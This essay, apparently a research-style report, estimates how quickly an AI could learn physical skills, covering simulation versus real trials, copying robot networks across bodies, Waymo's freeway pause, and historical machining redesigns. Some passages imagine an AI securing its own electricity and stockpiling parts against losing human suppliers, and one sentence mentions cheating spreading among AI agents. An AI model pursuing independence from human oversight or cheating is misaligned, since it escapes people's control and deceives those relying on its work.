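I think the argument that simulation can replace physical trials holds for jobs such as moving parts around a factory, where people already know which quantities matter. It doesn't hold for a new chemical process or an unfamiliar material, where finding out what matters is most of the work. Between these extremes, a few real examples can help a lot. In *DEXTERA* (2026), three kinds of network trained only in simulation averaged 16% to 37% on real robots. Adding a limited number of physical demonstrations raised the averages to between 56% and 68%.

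### Telling a safe substitute from a false one

Simulation can most safely replace physical trials when the parts are rigid, their shapes are known, the contact between them is firm, and sensors let the robot correct its errors as it goes. In *Force-Driven Hook Disassembly via Constraint-Aware Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot trained in simulation pulled a rigid, star-shaped peg out of its hole in all 20 real attempts. The robot's training had included that kind of fit. Simulation is much less safe when the result depends on surface condition, slow chemical change or anything else that nobody has modelled.

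The most obvious sign that a simulation is a poor substitute for physical trials is a change that matters little in simulation but a great deal in reality. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot to take over a retractor, an instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon. The full system marked the instrument in the camera image. Without this marking, the success rate for grasping it fell from 94% to 88% in simulation, and from 90% to 22% on the real robot.

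Removing the random variation can have the same effect. Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision network without it, and its average error in the cube's orientation was four degrees in simulation but 129 degrees with real cameras. With the variation, the error was about seven degrees in simulation and eight with real cameras, so anyone who compared only the simulated results would have chosen the wrong network.

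The AI should therefore test several versions on the real machine, including some that did less well in simulation. In *LoComposition* (2026), one version of a four-legged robot's controller mastered harder terrain in simulation than another. On a real course with platforms and a ramp, that version failed all five attempts, while the other succeeded in four of five. Five trials of each were enough to show that the simulated ranking was unreliable for that course.

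A simulation can also be too pessimistic. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates in 15 conditions, and the real robot did better in 13. When putting four unfamiliar objects of familiar kinds into a bin, it succeeded in 11 of 21 attempts, but only 1 of 21 in simulation. An AI that relied on this simulator might have rejected a skill that worked about half the time, then spent weeks looking for another.

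## Copying a learned skill from one machine to another

A welder can't copy her skill to her apprentices, so each of them has to spend years learning it. A robot's skill is stored as a long list of numbers, the *weights* of its neural network, and anyone who has the file can load it into another robot. π0.7, a robot model from 2026, has about five billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 10 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 80 seconds. An AI might therefore have to learn each skill only once, however many machines will use it.

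### Hinton's mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop neural networks, described the difference in a 2022 paper quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). He calls a computation *mortal* if its learned values are useful only on the hardware that learned them, so that the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. He calls the knowledge in digital computers immortal because the same weights work on any suitable machine. A brain is mortal in this sense because no two brains have the same cells and connections, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head.

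Engineers might deliberately choose mortal hardware, where a learned skill is tied to the machine that learned it. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that analog chips can save a lot of power by using their own physics to calculate. But manufacturing leaves every chip slightly different, and a network that learns on one chip adapts to that chip's irregularities.

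A robot has a digital computer and an analog body. Its weights will run on another robot's computer, but anything the robot has learned about the slack in its own gripper or the tilt of its own camera helps only with those parts. Some of its skill is therefore tied to its hardware and lost with it, and the larger that share is, the less well copying works.

Copies can also pool what they learn from practice. Surgeons can't do this, although they can tell their colleagues about a difficult operation. In the simplest method, every robot sends records of its attempts to a central computer, which trains one network on all of them and sends the new weights back. In another method, each robot calculates how its own experience should change the weights, and the central computer averages the changes. Averaging works well only if the copies started from the same weights and their weights haven't since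 become very different.

### Google's robot arms

In an early demonstration of pooling at Google, between 6 and 14 robot arms spent two months picking household and office objects out of bins (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*). The arms made about 800,000 attempts, and people only switched the system on and changed the objects. At the same pace, a single arm would have taken between one year and a little over two.

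The network learned to predict, from a camera image, whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp. About half the attempts used random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The rest used the latest version of the network, which the researchers updated four times on all the arms' attempts so far, so the work still took about five rounds.

By the end, an arm failed in 20 of 100 attempts. In a separate test of emptying a bin, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed 47.5% of the time, and one trained on all of it failed 17.5%.

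The arms were identical at first, but their grippers wore into different shapes, and their cameras pointed at slightly different angles. Levine and colleagues regarded these differences as useful, for the same reason that developers vary a simulation at random. The arms also used a new camera image after each movement to correct their course. When the researchers had an arm choose its grasp from a single image, it failed in 43 of 100 attempts, partly because it couldn't adjust for variations in the gripper or for objects that moved. Levine and colleagues doubted that the skill would carry over to a very different robot, or from flat surfaces to shelves.

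### Moving a skill to a different body

Researchers have since pooled data from many kinds of robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined more than a million recordings from 22 robot bodies, contributed by 21 institutions. For *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind trained a single network to control a pair of small arms, a pair of larger Franka arms and a humanoid, then tested each robot on tasks that only another robot had practised. Networks trained on one robot's data did poorly, and the shared network did significantly better. The humanoid had the least data of its own and gained most from the other robots' data. But a training method meant to align the robots' movements helped the humanoid less than it helped the other robots, perhaps because its body was so different.

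By April 2026, a skill could move to a different robot with little apparent loss. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, used a neural network to fold a T-shirt with a pair of large, heavy UR5e arms, although most of the folding data came from a smaller robot and none came from the UR5e. The network succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. They also knew the smaller robot but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. People using the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the network changed the technique and brought the larger arms straight down.

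The network had already trained on other tasks with the UR5e, though, so it was combining a skill it had learned with a body it had trained on. Transferring a skill to a body missing from the training data is harder. In *SkelWAM* (2026), a network succeeded in 43.3% of 1,000 attempts across ten new bodies, compared with 7.1% for the best earlier method tested. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports that general-purpose robot models almost never succeeded on five new arms in simulation, while a specially designed network averaged 80.2%.

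That network received no information about the robot's joints. It worked only with the positions of objects relative to the gripper, which are much the same for any arm. *PointPilot* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its network predicts how the object should move, and a separate program calculates the joint movements for each arm. In simulation, the researchers compared it with X-VLA, a more conventional model. These are the success rates for two of their tasks:

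| Task | Model | Original arms | ARX arms | Piper arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a roller | PointPilot | 98% | 85% | 79% |
| Grab a roller | X-VLA | 100% | 79% | 21% |
| Shake a bottle | PointPilot | 100% | 93% | 75% |
| Shake a bottle | X-VLA | 100% | 90% | 41% |

X-VLA did at least as well on the original arms, so testing it only on those arms would not have shown how badly it would do on the Piper.

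*OmniAct* (Krishna, 2026) takes the opposite approach, giving the network a description of the robot's joints and training it on a million simulated bodies. The network succeeded 63.0% of the time on bodies and scenes that were not in its training data, compared with 17.8% for π0.5, an older model from the same family as the shirt-folding model.

Some of the loss occurs because the new robot's gripper looks unfamiliar to the network in the camera images. *Cloak* (2026) hid the gripper in the images from the wrist camera. The average share of a task completed then fell only from 88.0% on the original robot to between 81.8% and 86.3% on three new bodies, one of which had a hand instead of a gripper. A rival method completed 60.2% with the same hand. A network that fails on a new body may therefore still have most of the skill.

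A little practice on the new body can make up some of the difference. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind can adapt a model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. But in test results Google DeepMind (2026) published the same day, success on one new robot, the SO101, rose from 6.7% to only 53.3% with more hours of practice. A factory couldn't use a robot that fails nearly half the time, so "adapted" here means only that the robot has made a good start.

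### What remains to be done on each robot

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that remains after copying a model to another robot. Somebody has to connect the model to the robot's own commands and calibrate them, since the same gripper command can have different physical effects on two robots. The robot then has to make firm contact without crushing anything, stop safely when something goes wrong, and recover. The survey classifies 21 groups of methods by the main work each left undone. It lists none under safety and recovery, and Domae and colleagues conclude that robot-model researchers have not yet made safety and recovery a central goal.

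They also note that the engineers who install industrial robots do much of this work through experience and tacit knowledge. So an AI that copies a welder's skill to a thousand robots may also need the installers' know-how. It could learn and copy that too, but it would need experience of many different installations, because practice on a single robot wouldn't show how installations vary.

How well a skill transfers also depends on which robot first learned it. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), networks trained on one robot hand often learned tricks that worked only on that hand. The hand with the largest range of motion produced the skills that transferred best overall. If a skill will be copied to many kinds of robot, it might therefore be better for an AI to learn it on several of them from the start, even if this takes longer.

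**Wear and calibration.** Robots that start out identical wear differently, as Google's grippers showed, which makes a copied skill harder to check. Suppose 20 robots share the 600 test runs needed to show a failure rate below one in 200, so that each does 30. If one has a bent gripper and fails 5% of the time, it has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of completing its runs without a failure, so the fleet could pass with a faulty robot in it. Measuring every gripper would probably catch the fault sooner than more test runs.

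**Local conditions.** A robot can also fail because the place is new. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) separates a change of scene from a change of robot, and describes a model that handled new scenes without extra data, but only on a kind of robot it had already been trained on. Success in a second kitchen is therefore weak evidence that a skill will work on a different robot, and vice versa. In a power station, the robot and the scene may both change at once, and the pipework may no longer match the drawings.

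**Supply of robots.** A copied skill needs a robot to run it. Robots are getting cheaper, and Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) puts the price of a capable two-armed set-up as low as $2,000, though the company sells access to a model for such robots and benefits if people buy them. Arms at that price can't lift a pump. The shirt-folding result suggests a partial solution, which Ai and colleagues point out. People could teach a skill on cheap, light arms, and the AI could then move it to heavy industrial ones. Some factories already have those, so some of the work could start without new robots.

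### One driver for Waymo's whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has taken copying further than any robot laboratory. One driving system runs its whole fleet, so a new car doesn't have to learn to drive. But before launching in a new city, Waymo has still mapped the streets and tested the cars there with trained people on board.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it operated in 13 areas but drove on freeways in only five of them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Copying the software to the other eight would have been easy. Permits, demand for rides and the company's caution may all have helped keep freeway rides out of those areas, so we can't work out from these numbers how long the technical checks took.

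That month, the freeway service stopped everywhere. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes a separate incident in which a driverless Waymo tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, including for testing. Waymo planned to continue tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

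California's order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo also paused freeway rides there while it evaluated the cars' performance. Because the same software drives every car, the company had to assume that a car in Miami might repeat the mistake three cars had made near Burlingame. If each car had its own driver, that mistake would be no reason to stop the cars in Miami. Rides continued on city streets, which posed a different problem for the software.

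Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, and Technopolis News reports that the problem persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps, so a single odd closure doesn't explain it. Something unusual about the closure, such as badly placed cones, may still have misled the cars, and human drivers sometimes enter closures too.

### The same fault in every copy

Copying a skill also copies its faults. Suppose a different crew runs each of 100 power stations, and each crew has an independent 1% chance of mishandling a certain emergency. If the emergency reaches all the stations, one fails on average, and there is almost no chance that ten do. Now suppose copies of a single network run all 100, and the network has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong response. The average is still one, but either every station fails or none does. An AI that needs electricity could survive the loss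 of one station much more easily than the loss of 100.

A second copy is also a poor check on the first, because it has the same faults from the start and is likely to make the same mistake. This is a worse problem than the cheating that spread through Google DeepMind's agents, because some of those agents noticed the cheating and refused to join in.

An AI could avoid copying the same fault to every plant by training different networks for different plants, but then it would have to learn the skill several times. It could also update a few plants first and wait for problems, but the wait could be long. A fault that appears once in 10,000 days of a machine's operation would take 1,000 days on average to show up in a group of ten machines. In a group of 10,000 it would take only one day, but by then all 10,000 would have the fault.

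Corrections copy as easily as faults, so a fix can reach the whole fleet the day it is found. Finding a fix that works takes longer. California's November order came nearly six months after the May incidents, and it stays in force until Waymo shows that its corrections are effective.

### Time to copy and time to fit

For an estimate of the delay, the time to copy a skill is too short to matter. The time to fit it to each site, including calibration, local practice and checking, often does matter. If learning the skill takes L days, fitting it takes F days per site, and the AI can fit k of its N sites at once, the total is about

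L + F × (N/k) days,

with N/k rounded up to a whole number. Suppose L is 100 days, F is 30 days and there are 200 sites. Fitting them one at a time would take the total to 6,100 days, or almost 17 years. Fitting 20 at once brings it down to 400 days, and fitting all of them at once to 130. The AI can copy the know-how of its installers, so k depends mostly on how many robots, measuring instruments and human helpers it has.

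These totals assume that the AI needs all 200 sites. If it can survive with one power station, the estimate should include F only once, because the other 199 sites can wait. F should also fall with experience, because after 20 sites the AI will know which measurements usually matter.

Copying may save less time than it seems to. If all 200 sites had the equipment to learn the skill separately, they could all learn it in parallel in about 100 days. That would take 200 times as many trials as learning it once and copying it, so copying mainly saves equipment and materials. Pooling trials across machines can shorten the learning itself, as it did for Google's robot arms, until the number of rounds becomes the limit.

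The right value for F depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For a robot whose mistakes are easy to undo, a few hours or days is reasonable. Almond's metal-finishing robot, for example, took four days. For work where a rare mistake could kill someone or wreck the plant, the estimate should follow Waymo's example and allow months, even if the same network already uses the skill elsewhere.

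## Redesigning work so that the skill is no longer needed

An AI can avoid learning a skill by changing the work. If two gun parts fit together only after a craftsman has filed them, the AI could learn to file, or it could machine the parts accurately enough to fit without filing. Manufacturers have tried changes like this for more than two centuries. They usually eliminated only part of the skill and had to get the rest elsewhere, often from toolmakers or programmers. The changes took decades, but much of that time went into inventing methods that an AI could now look up.

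### Gun parts that fit without filing

Eighteenth-century gunsmiths filed the parts of each musket lock, the mechanism that fires the gun, until they worked together, so a part from one lock usually didn't fit another. In France, Honoré Blanc made locks with interchangeable parts, but Works in Progress describes him shaping them by hand with a file and a lathe. He copied a model part, using gauges to check the size and jigs to guide the tool. With this method, the gunsmith no longer had to fit parts to one another, but he still had to be very good at filing.

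The US Army's Ordnance Department took up the idea of interchangeable parts in 1815. That year the superintendent of its Springfield Armory called a similar plan ridiculous, because the tools would wear and the parts would stop matching. According to Raber, Malone and colleagues (1989), in *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms*, inspectors in 1828 took apart five Springfield gun locks that were about eight years old and tried each part in the other four, which gave 20 swaps for each kind of part. The mainspring fitted in 14 of the 20, the hammer in three and the pan, which holds the priming powder, in none. It took until 1849 for the parts to be so alike that workers could harden them before assembly, even though hardened parts are difficult to file.

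John Hall, a gunmaker from New England, had done this earlier on a smaller scale. He signed a contract for 1,000 rifles in 1819 and, according to the National Park Service's *John H. Hall*, spent several years equipping workshops at Harpers Ferry and perfecting his machines. American Rifleman's *America's Early Gunmakers* dates the work on the rifles from April 1820 to December 1824, and notes that Hall hired more machinists than gunsmiths. By 1834, Simeon North was making the same rifle in Connecticut, with parts that fitted Hall's. The Museum of Connecticut History's *Gun Making Firsts* credits the historian Merritt Roe Smith with recognising the importance of these rifles, which were the first fully interchangeable weapons made at two separate factories.

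Many nineteenth-century writers claimed that machines had eliminated skilled handwork. The file marks on surviving Springfield locks show that they hadn't. Workers finished the parts by hand throughout the century, and the armory's payrolls show how slowly the balance changed:

| Year | Share of production labour spent filing metal parts | Share spent shaping them by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | 23% | 3% |
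| 1840 | 26% | 10% |
| 1864 | 23% | 28% |
| 1878 | 12% | 43% |
| 1898 | 11% | 45% |

Machines took over the rough cutting, but at first the redesign needed more skill with a file. Milling a tumbler, a small pivoting part of the lock, left the filer with a tenth of the physical work. Yet in 1864, filing still accounted for just over half the labour of making a tumbler, and it earned the highest pay. The filers had become more precise, and the variation between supposedly identical parts fell from about 3% in the early years to less than 0.3% by the 1880s. Raber and colleagues think Springfield achieved interchangeable parts in the 1840s mainly because enough workers had learned to file this well.

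The filer did lose some of his old skills, since he no longer had to plan the job himself or cope with such uneven iron, but he gained a feel for how closely a part fitted its gauge. A new class of workers, called jobbers, made and sharpened the cutters and built the fixtures that held the parts. Some hand filing continued until perhaps 1931. In *From the American System to Mass Production*, the historian David Hounshell found a similar gap between reputation and practice at Singer, the sewing-machine company, where fitters were still filing parts in the 1880s.

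Hardening the metal remained a separate craft. The 1828 inspectors found that about half the lock plates were too soft, a defect that gauges for size and shape could not detect. Workers had no instruments to control the heat treatment, and the armory didn't get a professional metallurgist until 1918.

Today, an AI wouldn't face this delay of more than 30 years, because it could buy accurate machine tools and gauges. It might not even need perfectly matching parts. In the First World War, workers assembled one version of the Enfield rifle by searching through piles of parts for ones that fitted. When the manufacturers standardised the parts for a later version, one worker could assemble more than five times as many rifles. An AI that measured every part could do the search by computer and get much of this benefit with less accurate machines. But broken parts would be harder to replace, because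 each replacement would have to fit the particular parts around it.

### Taylor's 26 years of cutting metal

Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, wanted to replace machinists' judgement about how fast to run a lathe and how thick a layer of metal to remove with calculation. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor recalls getting permission in 1880 for experiments he expected to last six months. They lasted 26 years, with interruptions. His team recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel.

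Taylor's team found that the answer depended on twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the composition and shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and how well water cooled the tool. The softest steel could be cut 100 times as fast as the hardest, the best tool steel allowed seven times the speed of the worst, and a good stream of water increased the cutting speed by 41%. To study one variable, the team had to hold the other eleven constant, which Taylor found much harder than measuring the one being studied.

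One of his formulas relates the cutting speed V, in feet per minute, to the time T, in minutes, that the tool has to last:

V = 90/T^(1/8).

A tool that has to last only 20 minutes instead of 90 can therefore run (90/20)^(1/8), or about 1.2, times as fast. The gain is small because even a slightly higher speed wears the tool out much sooner.

At first, the formulas took too long to solve to be useful in the workshop. A good mathematician needed two to six hours to work out the speed for one job, which was longer than most jobs took. Taylor's team searched for a shortcut on and off for 15 years, and several well-known mathematicians told them there wasn't one. They finally built a slide rule that gave the answer in under half a minute.

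To demonstrate his methods, Taylor went to a factory with about 300 workers and let the superintendent, who thought he was boasting, choose a typical machine. A first-class machinist had run it for ten or twelve years. With new pulleys, better-shaped tools and speeds from the slide rule, the machine did the same kinds of job 2.5 to nine times as fast. The shop already used the new high-speed steel, so the steel doesn't explain the gain. These are Taylor's own figures, and he was selling his methods, but the result is plausible because a machinist who rarely changes his speeds can't find out that they are wrong.

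In the factories Taylor reorganised, a specialist in a planning office used the slide rule to choose the speed and sent the machinist written instructions, although Taylor's 1906 paper, extracts of which appear in *Machine Work Study* (2020), describes the rule as simple enough for an ordinary workman. Several foremen then taught the machinist to follow the instructions. Choosing a speed no longer depended on experience, but the factory now needed people to plan, teach and look after the tools.

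### What an AI with many lathes could save

A hundred lathes working day and night would finish the tests in three weeks, assuming 50,000 experiments that each need a 20-minute cut and 40 minutes to change the tool and record the result. One lathe would take almost six years. A computer would do the calculations that held Taylor up for 15 years in a fraction of a second.

The time an AI could save on the false starts is harder to estimate. Taylor took about 14 years to find a good way to compare tools, which was to measure the speed that ruined each one in 20 minutes. Shorter tests had given erratic results, and tests of 30 or 40 minutes used up too much of the uniform metal he needed. He also spent six months judging tools by whether they became slightly discoloured, before he realised that this was a poor measure. An AI could test several durations and measures of wear in a single round,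 so these mistakes might delay it by only days.

Other discoveries required trying something that experts had ruled out. Makers of self-hardening tool steel warned customers never to use water on it. When Taylor's team tried a heavy stream of water in 1894 and 1895, the tools cut about a third faster. An AI that had learned only from the manuals might not have tested water.

The discovery of high-speed steel was partly an accident. Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, recounts how Taylor tried to show a group of foremen that tools made from one brand of steel were the best, but they performed worst. He suspected that somebody had overheated them, so he and a colleague tested tools heated to a range of temperatures. As they expected, moderate overheating ruined the tools. But above about 1,725°F (940°C), the tools got better the closer they came to melting. Tools treated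 this way did two to four times as much work as others. An AI would have found this without the accident if it had spread its first round of tests over the whole temperature range, but not if it had started from the metallurgy of the time and tested only the temperatures that seemed sensible.

Taylor thought that, with what he knew by 1906, he could have repeated the whole programme in four or five years. With a hundred lathes, it might take a few months, mostly spent making tools and obtaining enough uniform steel. An AI without his knowledge of how to run the tests would need more rounds, so a year seems a reasonable guess. It could start using the results much sooner. The savings from Taylor's first six months of experiments more than covered their cost, and even crude rules were better than guesswork.

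Changing the factory took longer than changing the machine. Output per worker took up to three years to double across the shop, which Taylor blamed on the time needed to change the habits of its 300 or so workers. An AI that ran all the machines itself could skip this step, but it would still have to fit the new pulleys.

### Recording the machinist or writing a program

After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate machine tools. In *record-playback*, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. General Electric built a system like this in the late 1940s. In *numerical control*, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and coded them as numbers. The US Air Force paid for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers demonstrated a working machine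 in 1952. Numerical control became the standard method.

The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that efficiency alone doesn't explain why managers chose numerical control over record-playback. Record-playback still depended on the machinist, who could demand higher pay or slow down. Numerical control moved decisions about the work into an office, and Noble thought that managers, who were facing strikes and strong unions, preferred it largely for that reason.

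There are good objections to Noble's argument. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that no machinist could have cut smoothly by hand, so there would have been no good performance to record. A recording also preserves the machinist's hesitations and mistakes, and even a small change in the design may require a new one, whereas a programmer can correct a single number. Noble could reply that most machine shops never made such complicated parts, and that the Air Force's money gave numerical control a big advantage before anyone had properly tried recording. Managers' wish for control probably affected how some firms used the machines, but it is a weaker explanation for why numerical control also won in workshops with little conflict.

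Whatever managers intended, they still needed the machinists at first. Bohn explains that programmers lacked much of what machinists knew about when to adjust a cut. One common problem is *chatter*, in which the tool vibrates against the metal and damages both. A machinist hears a loud, high-pitched noise, stops the vibration and may be able to repair the surface. The early machines couldn't reliably distinguish that noise from other workshop sounds, so programmers ran them more slowly to be safe. Broken tools caused similar trouble, and manufacturers took years to build machines that could detect them.

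Engineers later found a better way to reduce chatter by redesigning the machine's structure so that it vibrated less. The machine could then run faster, and there was less chatter to listen for. Slowing the cut also avoids the need for a skilled listener, but it permanently lowers output.

Record-playback has since returned in a more capable form, with robot makers training neural networks on the recorded movements of human operators. A network can respond to camera images, while the old tape repeated the same movement even if the part had slipped. For an AI with a willing expert and a simple job, recording could well be quicker than working everything out from a drawing.

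### Planning how to make a part

Numerical control directs the machine's movements, but someone still has to decide how to hold the part, which tools to use and what order to make the cuts in. In April 2025, an AI researcher who had machined prototype parts for rocket engines tested whether leading models could make these decisions. He gave them a picture of a small, slender brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it with an ordinary milling machine and lathe. Most machinists in a small workshop would consider the job routine.

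All the models failed. Most couldn't describe the part correctly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the part's features in about one attempt in four, but its plans were still unworkable. It usually proposed clamping one end in a holder, machining some features, and then turning the holder to drill a hole at the end still clamped inside it. Its plans also didn't account for the risk that such a thin part would bend or chatter.

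To prevent chatter, Gemini suggested supporting the far end of the part, which is standard advice for long pieces. On soft brass this thin, pressure from the support could make the part bow. The researcher instead started with a bar about four times as thick and cut it to size in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal supported the part. Machinists had taught him this trick, which contradicts the usual guidelines.

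The newer models he tried in 2026 were somewhat better at seeing the part but hardly any better at planning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed no improvement. A preview of DeepSeek V4 spotted details that other models missed, then proposed drilling a hole in the wrong direction. The results come from one part and one judge, and newer models, including GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2, have come out since. Even so, the failure is striking in systems that do so well at mathematics and programming.

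The models also had to answer in text, without the software that machinists use. Machining software can simulate most cuts accurately, and it would show a drill hitting a holder if someone had entered the holder's shape. An AI could therefore propose many plans and use the software to reject the impossible ones. Breaking the task into smaller steps may also help. An engineer asked models to read the permitted errors from technical drawings. They failed when he asked for everything at once, but got about 90% right when he gave examples and asked about one feature at a time. However, reading a drawing is easier than planning the work, and getting one dimension in ten wrong would ruin most parts.

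A more thorough redesign would change the part itself. An AI designing a new machine could make the brass piece shorter and thicker, or replace it with two simpler pieces. It would have less freedom with a spare part for an existing power station, because the replacement has to fit the old machine. So this kind of redesign helps more with building new equipment than with maintaining old equipment.

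### Replacing the cutting tool with a spark

Changing the physical process can make a whole body of know-how irrelevant. *Electrical discharge machining* removes metal with sparks that vaporise a little of the surface at a time. Bohn points out that the metal's hardness, which had the largest effect of any variable on Taylor's list, then no longer matters. The metal's melting point and conductivity matter instead.

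Until the early 1990s, stray voltage in the new process corroded the surface of some parts, which then needed a lot of polishing. Manufacturers eventually designed power supplies that reduced the damage. A related process dissolves the metal with an electric current. The current is so hard to predict that in 2005 engineers still had to find the right tool shape by trial and error.

Some knowledge carried over, including how to measure the finished part and control the machine's movements. Bohn thinks new processes also mature faster than metal cutting did, partly because engineers can start with the experimental methods that Taylor had to develop. An AI deciding whether to switch should compare how many trials it would need to learn the old skill with how many it would need to make the new process reliable. A process that other firms have used for 20 years is a much safer choice than a new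 one, even if the new one looks simpler.

### When the skill disappears and when it moves

The Italian gunmaker Beretta went through all of these changes and took about ten years to absorb each one. Bohn's figures, from a study by Ramchandran Jaikumar, are for the smallest workable factory under each system. "Support staff" here includes planners, engineers and quality specialists.

| System | Year Beretta adopted it | Support staff | Production workers | Share of work spent correcting faults |
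|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early machine tools | 1810 | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| Interchangeable parts | 1860 | 20 | 130 | 50% |
| Taylor's methods | 1928 | 60 | 240 | 25% |
| Statistical quality control | 1950 | 100 | 200 | 8% |
| Numerical control | 1976 | 50 | 50 | 2% |
| Computer-integrated manufacturing | 1987 | 20 | 10 | 0.5% |

Until 1950, each redesign moved more know-how to support staff. After that, the number of support staff also fell, although they came to outnumber the production workers. Some of the know-how that had moved to support staff must therefore have ended up in software and better machines. The remaining production workers needed more knowledge than before, because the most advanced machines had individual quirks that somebody had to diagnose on the spot.

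A skill is most likely to disappear when an instrument can measure everything the worker used to judge and the machine can keep everything else steady. The slide rule could replace the machinist's choice of speed because Taylor had found the variables that mattered. Where tools wear, materials vary or new jobs keep arriving, some of the skill usually moves to whoever handles those changes. In 1847, for example, Thomas Harvey offered Springfield a set of machines that he estimated would make 144,000 screws for $600 instead of $2,880. Three men could tend them without knowing how to make a screw by hand, but he also allowed for a machinist to come in occasionally to repair, sharpen and adjust the tools.

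Moving a skill from operators to a toolmaker saves a manufacturer money even if the skill is just as hard to learn, because the manufacturer can train one toolmaker instead of a hundred operators. It would save an AI much less time, because once one robot had learned the operator's job, the AI could copy the skill to the other 99. An estimate of the delay should therefore depend on the number and difficulty of the distinct skills that remain after a redesign, rather than on the number of workers it replaces.

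An AI can also buy a tool from a supplier instead of learning the skill of making it. Bohn gives two conditions for this to work. First, there must be few connections between making the tool and using it, and almost all of them must run from the maker to the user. Second, both sides must understand these connections and be able to measure them. For example, a workshop buying a lathe needs to know how accurately it cuts, but the lathe's maker doesn't need to know what the workshop will produce. Relying on a supplier is much harder if the tool works only after its maker has spent months adjusting it to one customer's process.

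Buying a machine can remove the need for a skill, but only while replacement parts are available. Suppose an AI buys a machine that resurfaces worn valves automatically but needs a new spindle every two years. The AI doesn't need to know how to make spindles as long as it can order them. If it expects to lose its human suppliers, it could store 20 spindles and delay needing that knowledge by 40 years, provided the spindles don't deteriorate in storage and no other part fails first.

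## Adding up the delay in three worked estimates

The delay for any one project is the sum of three terms:

delay = time to obtain equipment and people + (rounds × time per round) + time to fit each new site.

Each round takes the cycle time plus the time to choose and set up the next trials. Hiring experts can remove most of the rounds, though it adds a little to the first term because somebody has to find them. Simulation shortens the middle term only if it replaces whole rounds. With copying, the AI goes through the rounds once for all its sites. Redesign can remove a skill from the sum, though it may add time for new machines to the first term.

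Adding up the steps usually overestimates the delay, because some of them overlap. Suppose all the equipment takes 12 months to arrive, learning takes ten months and fitting the sites takes three. That adds up to 25 months. But if the first machine arrives after four months and the AI starts learning on it then, learning ends in month 14 and fitting in month 17. The delay is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. In this example, getting the first machine sooner would shorten the delay, but getting the last one sooner wouldn't.

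Few people have published estimates like this. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, calls for more of them. It suggests choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and what machines it has, and then working out how long the technology would take. It answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that if a billion AIs with the ability of human experts could build something in a few years, smarter ones surely could too. But if those expert-level AIs would be slow, we still don't know how much faster a superhuman learner would be. The three estimates here therefore assume a superhuman learner from the start and cover only the time it can't save.

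### The sapphire measurement in three weeks

Suppose an AI's task is to match the Moscow group's high Q using only what the group had published, including its 1985 book. Assume it already has fifty vacuum chambers with lasers and crystals, and robots that can hang a crystal as well as a physicist.

According to Collins, a good crystal has to ring for about 20 minutes. Even with Glasgow's original pumping time of two and a half hours, and an assumed two hours for hanging, greasing and clamping, a run takes less than five hours. One round a day (assumed) leaves time for cleaning and breakdowns. At that rate, the AI could try in one day the twenty suspensions that took Glasgow three weeks.

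The book mentions pork fat and shows a short thread, so the AI can put both on its list of things to vary, along with the thread's material, the amount of grease, the clamp and the pressure. It can't simply test these one at a time, because the energy losses add up:

1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (grease) + 1/Q (clamp) + …

Each Q on the right is the value the experimenter would measure if its source of loss were the only one. Suppose the values are 4×10⁸ for the crystal, 2×10⁷ for bad grease and 10⁸ for a poor clamp (all assumed). The measured Q is then 1.6×10⁷. Fixing the clamp first raises it only to 1.9×10⁷, a gain that is easy to mistake for chance, because the grease still causes most of the loss. But if the AI fixes the grease first, fixing the clamp raises Q fivefold, from 8×10⁷ to 4×10⁸. With fifty rigs, the AI can repeat each measurement often enough to notice a small gain,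 and can vary several settings at once.

Twenty rounds seem enough for this, though that number is an assumption. That makes 1,000 runs, about six times the 165 in Collins's invented report of a difficult measurement. Measuring a new crystal afterwards takes about a day, based on the seven two-hour runs in the same report. The total is 21 days.

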